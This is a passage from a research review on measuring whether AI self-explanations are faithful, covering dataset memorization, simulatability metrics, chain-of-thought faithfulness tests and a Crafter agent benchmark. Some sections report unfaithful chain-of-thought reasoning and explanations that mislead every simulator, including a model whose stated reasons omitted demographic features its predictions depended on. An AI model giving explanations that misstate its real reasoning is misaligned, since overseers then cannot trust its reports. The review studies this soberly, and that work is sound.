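Feature names alone can indicate which features are useful for prediction. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models the name of a feature and the outcome to be predicted, but no data, and asked for an importance score between 0 and 1. They then trained simple prediction models on the highest-scoring features and compared them with models trained on features that statistical methods had selected from the training data. Three of their 14 small datasets covered the same subjects as those Kim and colleagues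 used: Pima Indians Diabetes, COMPAS, and Credit-G, a version of the German Credit data. On average, the top 30% of features by GPT-4's scores predicted about as well as those chosen by established methods such as the LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features.

Memorization of published datasets doesn't fully explain this result. Four of the 14 datasets came out after the language models' training data ended. GPT-4's selection beat the best statistical method on one of these, about YouTube, and matched the best on another, about basketball. GPT-4 also did well on hospital records available only to people with special credentials. Scale mattered, since the smallest model in the study, Llama-2 7B, performed close to random on the basketball data.

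Jeong and colleagues also trained a boosted-tree model on each dataset, ranked its features by SHAP, and checked how closely the language models' scores followed that ranking. Agreement generally rose with language model size. SHAP values describe one trained model, yet a language model given only the column names could partly reproduce them without access to that model. The scores did not consistently follow SHAP or any other single measure of importance. Jeong and colleagues also point out that two datasets with identical feature names can have very different statistics, for instance because of selection bias. If a bank has already turned away most risky applicants, a familiar warning sign may have little predictive value in its loan records.

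### Remembering the table and knowing the subject

Language models may also have seen the datasets themselves. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this:

- The header test gives the model the first rows of the file and checks whether it can continue them word for word.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a row, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals.
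- The first token test checks only the beginning of the next row, which allows a statistical comparison with guessing the most common value.

A model that reproduces random values this precisely must have seen them before. GPT-4 showed memorization of the Pima diabetes data on all four tests. It could continue the opening rows of Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, but not random rows. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 showed memorization of the FICO credit data, which people can download only after registering, although both could list its feature names. Bordt and colleagues did not test COMPAS or German Credit.

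They then measured how much this familiarity helps with the task. They put 20 labelled examples in GPT-4's prompt and had it classify further cases. The data came in four formats: as published; with irrelevant digits slightly changed; with features renamed but not changed in meaning, and values rounded; and with feature names replaced by X1, X2 and so on, and all numbers rescaled. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on six of their datasets. The last three were not freely available online before 2022.

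| Dataset | As published | Digits changed | Renamed | Names and scales removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survivors | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult (income) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| ACS Income (2022 survey) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Intensive care | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO credit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Memory seems to have helped GPT-4 a great deal on the Titanic data, since changing a few irrelevant digits lowered its accuracy by 14 points. On diabetes, which GPT-4 had also memorized, the same change lowered accuracy by one point. Removing the names and scales lowered accuracy much more, and by about as much on the new datasets as on the old ones. On ACS Income, a dataset built to resemble Adult from data that language models could not have memorized, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 57% once the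 columns lost their meaning. Because the last format removes names and natural units together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Memory and subject knowledge should also have different effects on a simulation test. A guesser who remembered every label would match an 85% accurate model on 85% of ordinary probes and 50% of balanced ones. Someone who understands the subject expects certain patterns, and a classifier trained on typical cases will have learned many of the same ones. The two will therefore share some mistakes, which balancing does not remove. A newly collected dataset would prevent guessers from recalling labels, but they would still know that high glucose suggests diabetes.

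In the same study, a boosted-tree classifier was 75% accurate on the diabetes data and GPT-4 was 74% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 62% of patients. Depending on how their errors overlapped, they could agree on anywhere from 49% to 99%.

Kim and colleagues' tool-free explainer was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Bordt and colleagues found that open models had usually memorized only the opening rows of popular tables, which would suggest that Qwen3-8B's main advantage was subject knowledge. But they acknowledge that a model may have memorized more than their tests can extract. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that memorization tests of this type miss contamination in smaller and open-source models, and proposes comparing a language model's answers on altered versions of a table with those of simple non-neural baselines. Informal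 checks are even less conclusive. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o supplied the column names of a heart-disease dataset from a few sample rows, which shows that it recognized the data but not that it knew the labels.

How much the names matter also depends on the language model and the task. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance fell almost to chance without meaningful names and categories. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, found a much smaller effect on classification. They had Qwen2.5-7B select features from six datasets using summary statistics for each column. The columns had their real names, anonymous names, or names shuffled among them, and the model selected the same number of features each time. On the three classification tasks, real names raised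 the resulting classifier's AUROC by 0.016 over anonymous names and 0.008 over shuffled ones. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the three regression tasks, where the outcome is a number, the share of variation explained rose by 0.20 and 0.16, respectively.

Because the effect on classification was small, we shouldn't assume that every language model benefits greatly from familiar names. But Memar and colleagues hid the name of the outcome in all three conditions. The model's input could identify a column as ages without identifying what age was supposed to predict. An explainer in a simulation test is told what the classifier predicts, so it can make better use of the names.

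### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also raise the simulator's score by stating the output. Hase and Bansal tested people on new inputs to avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues, crediting a 2020 paper by Peter Hase and others, point out the same problem in early tests of free-text explanations, which had the simulator predict the output for the same input that was explained. "This applicant looks risky, so the model predicts default" makes the output easy to predict, but the simulator learns only that one output and nothing about how the target model assesses risk.

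That 2020 paper, which is separate from Hase and Bansal's experiment, proposed a corrected score called leakage-adjusted simulatability. The tester shows the simulator each explanation without its input. If the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The tester then computes the simulatability gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations and averages the two:

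LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀), where G = (1/n) Σ [c(x, e) − c(x)]

G₁ is the gain for leaking explanations, and G₀ is the gain for the rest. Within each group, n is the number of explanations. The term c(x, e) is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output from input x and explanation e, and 0 otherwise. The term c(x) is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output from x alone, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations state the output. On those 80, the simulator goes from 40 correct predictions to 80, a gain of 50 percentage points. On the other 20, it gets ten right with or without the explanation. The ordinary gain is 40 points, since the total rises from 50 correct to 90. The adjusted score is the average of the two groups' gains, (50 + 0)/2, or 25 points. An explainer can therefore no longer improve its score by leaking more often, though its leaks still contribute to the score.

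The adjustment works poorly for explanations that are informative but also suggest the output. "This applicant has defaulted before" is the history model's actual reason, but a simulator with knowledge of lending could infer the output from that sentence alone, so it would count as a leak. The adjustment also doesn't account for knowledge of the task. An explanation that gives sound advice about credit can help the simulator on the non-leaking items too, whether or not the model follows that advice.

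Testing on new inputs, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the original problem more directly. Mayne and colleagues also show the simulator the model's original output in both conditions, so repeating it in an explanation gives no advantage. An explanation that describes a specific edit and its result can still leak the answer to a probe that uses the same edit. Kim and colleagues reduce the weight of such probes to 0.3 in their tabular test.

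### Probes that need outside facts

Sometimes a simulator understands an explanation perfectly but still needs a fact that the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation gives the bird's weight as two grams and the pea's as one. The probe question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation makes clear that the model compares weights, but the simulator also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

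If the simulator and the model both use one gram as the weight of a bill, the simulator will probably predict the model's answer correctly, and the explanation will get credit for a fact it did not contain. If the model has the weight wrong, the simulator will probably predict incorrectly, and a faithful explanation will lose credit. Part of the score therefore measures whether the simulator and the model share the same general knowledge.

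Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their human annotators. A model had answered that monkeys do not outlive people, and its explanation gave the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would evidently compare lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

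Mayne and colleagues address this problem by using real records that are close to the original. They take a patient or employee from a dataset and look for others who differ in at most two features. The simulator receives both records in full, so it has the same facts about each case as the model. Real records also avoid the impossible combinations of features that they found when they applied an earlier method of editing inputs to breast cancer cases.

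This has a drawback, because well-known tabular datasets are a ready source of complete, similar records. Six of the seven datasets in their study are of this kind, including Pima diabetes and the census income data, two of the tables that Bordt and colleagues found at least partly memorized. The simulator no longer has to guess facts such as the weight of a dollar bill, but it probably has a good idea of who gets diabetes. Simulatability gain corrects for that knowledge, but not for any general medical knowledge that the explanation adds.

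### The same confusion in a test of chain of thought

Task accuracy can distort a faithfulness metric even when it uses no simulator. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed comparing a language model's answers with and without chain of thought. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model did not need the reasoning, which may just justify an answer it would have given anyway. They measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which the two answers match. In one family of proprietary models, unfaithfulness fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose again.

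The same arithmetic of agreement applies when comparing two answers from one model instead of answers from a target model and a guesser. A model that is right 95% of the time with chain of thought and 95% without it must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions. Its unfaithfulness score will therefore be at least 0.90, regardless of how it uses its reasoning. Agreement raises an explainer's score in a simulation test and counts against a model here, but in both cases some of the agreement results simply from being right.

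Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of openly available models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They noticed that weak models often favour a particular letter, such as A, regardless of the question. Such a model repeats its answer out of habit, and the metric counts the repetition as unfaithfulness. To correct for this, they asked each question again without chain of thought, with the options in a new order, and measured how often the model chose the same letter:

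normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by chain of thought) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling the options)

Normalization sharply reduced the apparent unfaithfulness of the small, weak models. Before normalization, a linear fit on accuracy explained almost none of the variation in unfaithfulness (R² = 0.025). Afterwards it explained most of it (R² = 0.740), and the more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a better model must have less faithful reasoning, and advise against using the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness. They also suggest that a capable model may have learned the relevant reasoning steps during training and use them even when it does not write them out. In that case, an unchanged answer would not show that the written steps were irrelevant.

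Some of the correlation probably comes from the normalization. When the options in a four-option question are shuffled, a model that is always right repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, because the correct answer has usually moved. Its answers with and without chain of thought always match, so its normalized unfaithfulness is 1.00/0.25, or 4. A model that guesses at random gets 0.25/0.25, or 1. One that always picks A without chain of thought, and half the time with it, gets 0.50/1.00, or 0.5. The denominator tends to shrink as accuracy rises, which raises the score. The R² of 0.740 is therefore good evidence that the normalized metric tracks accuracy, but weaker evidence that the original metric did. The case against the original metric depends more on models' habit of picking the same letter and on the way high accuracy forces answers with and without chain of thought to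 match.

Accuracy can also predict human judgements of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared metrics on a benchmark in which people had marked individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Flagging every chain that led to a wrong answer identified the unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.696, as good as or better than any purpose-built metric tested. Only a language model prompted to act as a judge did better, at 0.782. Flagging wrong answers worked this well because 69% of the chains marked unfaithful had ended in them.

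Bentham and colleagues found the opposite, that accuracy went with unfaithfulness. But they compared whole models by how often their answers changed, while Angdembay and colleagues compared single answers by how annotators judged the reasoning. Annotators may also judge reasoning more harshly when they can see that it led to a mistake, which is one of the dangers Jacovi and Goldberg saw in letting people grade faithfulness.

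Angdembay and colleagues analyzed correct and incorrect answers separately, which serves much the same purpose as balancing probes. Among correct answers, the metrics had some success, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67. Among incorrect answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, but the language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.679.

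## How much of an explanation's predictive value is specific to the model?

Simulatability gain leaves out what a simulator could predict without the explanation, but it still includes any improvement that comes from general knowledge of the task in the explanation. Researchers can estimate that improvement by giving the simulator an explanation from a different model and measuring how much of the gain remains. Mayne and colleagues did this with 18 language models that explain their own answers.

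In the study, a language model reads a description of, say, a patient and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease. In the same reply, it explains its answer, lists the most important factors and rates its confidence. The 18 target models come from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The experiments date from January 2026, and all five families now have newer versions.

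Six of the seven datasets are tables of data on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Each dataset provides 1,000 pairs of an original case and a probe. For the tables, the probe is another record that differs from the original in at most two features.

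Five language models act as simulators. Each sees the original case and the target model's answer to it. It then predicts the target's answer to the probe, once without the explanation and once with it. Each simulator is prompted to follow the target model's reasoning even where its own beliefs differ.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues score explanations by normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the gain divided by the largest gain that was possible:

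NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Qwen 3 32B, the simulators' average accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44% with the explanations. This gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8 gives an NSG of 35.6%, meaning the explanations removed a little over a third of the simulators' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, 0% would mean no benefit, and a negative value would mean the explanations made prediction worse. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%.

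On the six datasets that have correct answers, Qwen 3 32B was right only 55% of the time, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have matched it only about 55% of the time. The simulators did better, partly because they had seen the model's answer to a similar case. They may also tend to make the same predictions as the model, including the mistaken ones. The prior that matters here is therefore more about what a language model will predict than about who has heart disease.

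### Different measures, different rankings

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 36.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.18% | 81.44% | 35.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 30.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 28.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
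| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 11.0% | 48.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks first of the 18 models for accuracy with explanations but tenth for NSG, while Gemma 3 4B ranks ninth for accuracy and first for NSG. With explanations, Gemini 3 Flash is slightly easier to predict, but Gemma's explanations improved predictions more. The choice of simulators may have contributed to this, because Gemini 3 Flash is one of the five simulators and can partly predict itself just by answering the question. Three of the other simulators are also target models.

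The baseline also affects the ranking. In another test on the Qwen 3 family, the simulators made their baseline predictions from the probe alone, without the original case or its answer. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the largest gain in the family, although it has the smallest in the main results. This model gives almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, so a simulator learns a lot from seeing one answer and little from the explanation.

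Task accuracy doesn't predict NSG well. Gemini 3 Pro was right far more often than Gemma 3 4B, but its explanations had a lower NSG. Accuracy and NSG also follow different patterns when the answers are grouped by the target model's stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Share of answers that were correct | Simulation accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
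| High | 0.573 | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.119 |
| Medium | 0.581 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.102 |
| Low | 0.678 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.045 |

The low-confidence answers were correct most often, but their explanations helped simulators least, so a benchmark that graded explanations by answer accuracy would put these groups in the wrong order. The low-confidence row needs some caution because it covers only 2% of the predictions and the models used the rating very differently. From high to low confidence, the gain fell from 16.8 points to 2.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose from 11.4 to 27.1 for Qwen 3 14B.

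### Swapping the explanations

Mayne and colleagues raise the objection that any plausible explanation might help a simulator, either by giving it more context or by anchoring it to the original answer. To test this, they replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written about its own answer to the same question.

The replacement explanation had to come from a model that had given the same answer as the target model. Otherwise, the simulator might be given the target model's diagnosis of heart disease with an explanation arguing that the patient was healthy. Its accuracy could then fall because the explanation contradicted the diagnosis rather than because it came from a different model.

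In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had joined within the last two years. Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. The employee in the probe had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other's.

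Cases like this had only a small effect on the averages. The table covers the top three models in each family, and the last column is the second NSG divided by the first.

| Target family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's | Difference in points | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
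| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. But the simulators were wrong on only about 28% of probes without explanations, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG means only about 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand.

The difference is small enough that the choice of simulators could matter. According to the paper's main text, the simulators came from neither the target's family nor the explainer's, but the appendix formulas exclude only the explainer's family when explanations are swapped. If the researchers followed the formulas, the two NSG columns come from slightly different mixes of simulators.

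The result also depends on which models' explanations are swapped. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort, between 72% and 90% of the gain remained. The share was lowest for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, whose NSG fell from 31.6% to 22.7%.

### General help

One explanation for these results is that most of the benefit depends little on the target model. The simulators' errors offer some support for this. The simulators often predicted that the target model would change its answer when it did not. The table shows how often they made this error.

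| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

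Mayne and colleagues say that explanations correct a bias in the simulators. But an explanation usually supports the original answer, so it could reduce false predictions of change just by making the simulator less likely to predict any change. Another model's argument for the same answer would do that too.

How much else the explanations did depends on c, the share of probes on which the target model changed its answer:

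gain = (1 − c) × (fall in false changes) + c × (rise in real changes correctly predicted)

For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose by 10.9 points and false changes fell by 17.2 points. If c was 25%, the fall in false changes alone would have raised accuracy by 12.9 points, so the simulator must have become about 8 points worse at predicting real changes. Every other simulator except Gemini 3 Flash would also have become worse at this, assuming that the accuracy and false-change figures cover the same predictions. At the same value of c, always predicting "no change" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than three of the five simulators were without explanations. If c was above 37%, however, all five simulators became better at predicting real changes.

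The table also shows that NSG depends on the simulator even after normalization. Explanations removed about a third of the errors made by each of the three weaker simulators, but under a quarter of those made by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The simulators agreed fairly well on how to rank the target models (0.75 on a scale from 0, no agreement, to 1, complete agreement). NSG is therefore better for comparing models within one study than for comparing figures across studies that use different simulators.

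Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found stronger signs that simulators use general knowledge in text classification. Their probes were balanced so that the target model was right on half of them. Some simulators received only a task description and the class names, with no explanation or examples of the model's output. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, so these simulators must have matched at least 40% of the target model's mistakes on those datasets.

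Explanations then added little. In one test, a classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. For the dentist class, one method listed words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it, and another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both led to an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the target model generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse on their own. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the task themselves, though they say their evidence doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

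Hiding the class names didn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with codes such as "Class_0", the highest-scoring explanation was a dummy explanation that only gave the real name behind each code. It contained no information about how the target model decides, but it let the simulator go back to solving the task.

### Shared criteria

A more favourable interpretation of why most of the gain survives is that the models decide in similar ways. Another model's explanation would then help because it is also true of the target model.

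The bank's two classifiers follow different rules, so swapping their explanations removes most of the predictive value. If a simulator guesses at random when it has no explanation, its baseline accuracy is 50%. A true explanation of the history model raises its accuracy on that model to 100%, an NSG of 1. The income model's explanation provides only a fifth of that gain, raising accuracy to 60%, an NSG of 0.2. Language models have learned about heart disease and employment from much of the same text, so they probably have more in common than these two classifiers do.

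The averages can't show which interpretation is right, because they include many probes that the author and the target answer the same way. On those probes, an explanation that correctly predicts its author's answer also predicts the target's, whatever the target's reasons. The same-answer rule makes such agreement more likely, since it pairs models that already agree about the original case. Probes on which the two models disagree, like the one about the saleswoman, would be much more informative.

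If the models share criteria, an explanation can be faithful to the target model without being specific to it. It is still just as useful to someone who wants to predict that model. But a benchmark meant to show whether the explainer consulted the target model could be misleading, because an explainer could get most of the score by describing its own criteria.

### What kind of self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues conclude from the remaining advantage that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, and that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the models that wrote the swapped explanations had not studied the target model's outputs. Each was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the target's. An outsider who had seen several hundred of the target's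 answers might have explained the target better.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes a stricter standard from earlier work, under which self-reports should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same compute or less. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares a model's reports about itself with predictions by another model that sees the same prompt and output. A comparison with swapped explanations doesn't meet the stricter standard, because it tests only a few outsiders with almost no information about the target model.

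The advantage could also come from something other than introspection. In a LessWrong post, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that models might be able to introspect, or might simply have learned facts about themselves during training. Most of the models also produce a private reasoning trace before answering, which could inform their explanations. The Gemma models do not, and they had the smallest advantage of 1.7 points, or 0.8 when the researchers included the whole family.

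Models trained to explain computations provide better evidence of privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned several explainers on each target model, so models other than the target could also learn about it. The target still explained its own computations better than other models did, even when those models were more capable.

General self-descriptions have been less successful. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves, gave each description to other models as instructions, and compared the models' choices on 110 questions about preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, unrelated models already scored about 0.89, and the self-descriptions did not raise the average. A list of the describing model's actual answers to the same questions raised it to about 0.96, so the other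 models could imitate that model when they had the right information. Describing general preferences is a different task from explaining one answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-knowledge is useful wherever a model claims it.

### Inconsistent models, distant probes and different datasets

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by repeatedly sampling two models' answers and calculating the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's more common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of 35.6% and 34.9%. For Qwen, this corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 94%, so inconsistency accounts for roughly 6 of the 19 points by which the simulators fell short of perfect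 prediction. For Gemma, it accounts for about 3 points.

NSG also fell as the probes became less similar to the original case. Qwen 3 32B's score declined at each step as the researchers allowed up to one, three and then five features to differ. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis may not mention the features that matter for a very different patient. Allowing more features to differ therefore makes the test broader, but it also requires an explanation meant for only one case to cover others.

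The largest differences were between datasets. Average NSG was 42.8% on Pima Diabetes and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made simulators much worse at predicting its moral choices. Pima Diabetes is one of the tables that language models have memorized, and some of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations included a remark that the question seemed to come from that dataset. But the datasets differ in difficulty and many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that familiarity raised the score.

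The results were weaker on questions that did not come from tables. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues found an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations of two untrained Qwen models did not help any of five simulators. After training, the models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

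### Explanations that misled every simulator

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

These figures probably include some explanations that didn't mislead anyone, since the definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before they saw the explanation. Still, the simulators' errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, five simulators that were each wrong 19% of the time would all have been wrong on only about one probe in 4,000. The simulators must often have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the explanation, or started with the same wrong expectation.

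In one Moral Machines case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same and gave a similar justification. Exchanging the two models' explanations would have made little difference to their predictive value, because both were false in the same way. When an exchange makes little difference, the explanations may describe a rule that both models follow, or they may contain the same error.

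In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced black woman with the same job, age and education, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income dataset, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant features, and were not systematically hiding social bias.

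### A placebo control

Another way to look for general help is to give the simulator an explanation of the wrong case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included such a placebo in a study of a boosted-tree model that forecasts one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP values into short explanations for non-experts, then served as judges, making 2,730 judgments across five tasks. Apart from a few conditions in the first task, the judges always saw the SHAP values.

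| Task | Question for the judge | Judgments | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | How large is the forecast's error? | 720 | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Placebo control | How large is the forecast's error? | 600 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Changed inputs | Will the forecast rise, fall or stay similar? | 360 | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learning from examples | How large is the forecast's error? | 330 | 36.4% | 40.5% |
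| Corrupted inputs | Is the forecast reliable? | 720 | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the changed-inputs task, which accounts for 360 of the judgments, tests whether an explanation helps predict the model. Lukassen and colleagues altered the three most influential features and asked which way the forecast would move. In the error-size task, which they also describe as a simulation test, the judge already has the forecast and must estimate how far it is from the household's actual consumption, so even someone who could predict the model perfectly would have no advantage.

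On the changed-inputs task, the explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer ranges from a 21% reduction to more than a doubling, so a useful benefit remains possible. The explanations mostly restated in words the SHAP values that the judge could already see, so they had little to add.

In the placebo condition, each judge read an explanation of a different week's forecast. Accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo, 45.0% without an explanation and 47.9% with the right one. These differences mean little, because judges with the same information and no explanation had scored 41.7% in the first task. Average confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content.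 The evidence is suggestive, as the placebo's effect on confidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

The explanations' clearest effect was to make judges worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts. When the researchers fed the forecaster corrupted inputs, judges recognized that the forecast was unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations accurately described the SHAP values for the corrupted inputs, which made the forecasts seem reasonable.

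The placebo is the same forecaster's explanation of a different week, whereas the swap in Mayne and colleagues' study uses a different model's explanation of the same case. The placebo can therefore still contain true information about the forecaster, such as its typical error. Lukassen and colleagues used the placebo only for judging the size of errors. Including it in the changed-inputs task could have shown how much of an explanation's value for predicting the model comes from such general information.

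## Does a benchmark built on game-playing agents separate the two?

Kim and colleagues' tool-free explainer could do well on tables about diabetes and credit by using prior knowledge of roughly what a good classifier would predict. They therefore built a second benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, in which agents play a video game with different goals. Knowledge of the game should help less here, because explaining an agent's behavior also requires identifying that agent's goal.

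### The game and the three agents

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game, Crafter, as a simpler and faster relative of Minecraft. The player moves around a two-dimensional world, collects materials, makes tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. Many goals require a long series of steps. Collecting a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which in turn requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The game generates a new world for every episode, so a language model cannot have memorized the map as it might have memorized a public data table.

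Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Hafner's standard reward is mainly one point for each of 22 achievements, given the first time the agent completes it in an episode. Kim and colleagues trained three agents, Diamond Seeker, Item Hoarder and Pacifist, each with a different reward. Each agent has its own policy, the rule that selects an action in each state of the game.

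The paper gives an example of two agents that take the same action in the same state for different reasons. An explanation based on sensible play could fit that action for both agents and still be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the Diamond Seeker and the Item Hoarder are both chopping down a tree, the first because it needs wood for a pickaxe and the second because it collects whatever it can. If both then got a pickaxe, the Diamond Seeker might walk away while the Item Hoarder kept chopping. Similarly, the bank's two classifiers agree about most borrowers, so the difference between their rules is visible only in some cases.

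The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each of which combines an agent, a state and a question from a user.

| Kind of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | What is the model's immediate plan? |
| Why | 10 | Why does the model collect wood? |
| What if | 11 | Does the model change its action if its inventory is empty? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When does the model attack a monster? |

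Fifteen scenarios are about the Diamond Seeker, 14 about the Pacifist and 12 about the Item Hoarder. They use only 14 different states, and one Item Hoarder state appears in six scenarios. No state appears with more than one agent, so the scored scenarios include no direct comparison like the one in the paper's example.

### How the benchmark scores an explanation

The simulator, a language model called Qwen3-32B, reads the starting state, the user's question and the explanation, and writes five hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state that would test it, and the action the agent should take after the edit if the claim is true. An edit might replace one square of the map with grass or put six pieces of wood in the agent's inventory. The tester runs the agent on each edited state, and the explanation's score is the share of hypotheses for which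 the agent takes the predicted action.

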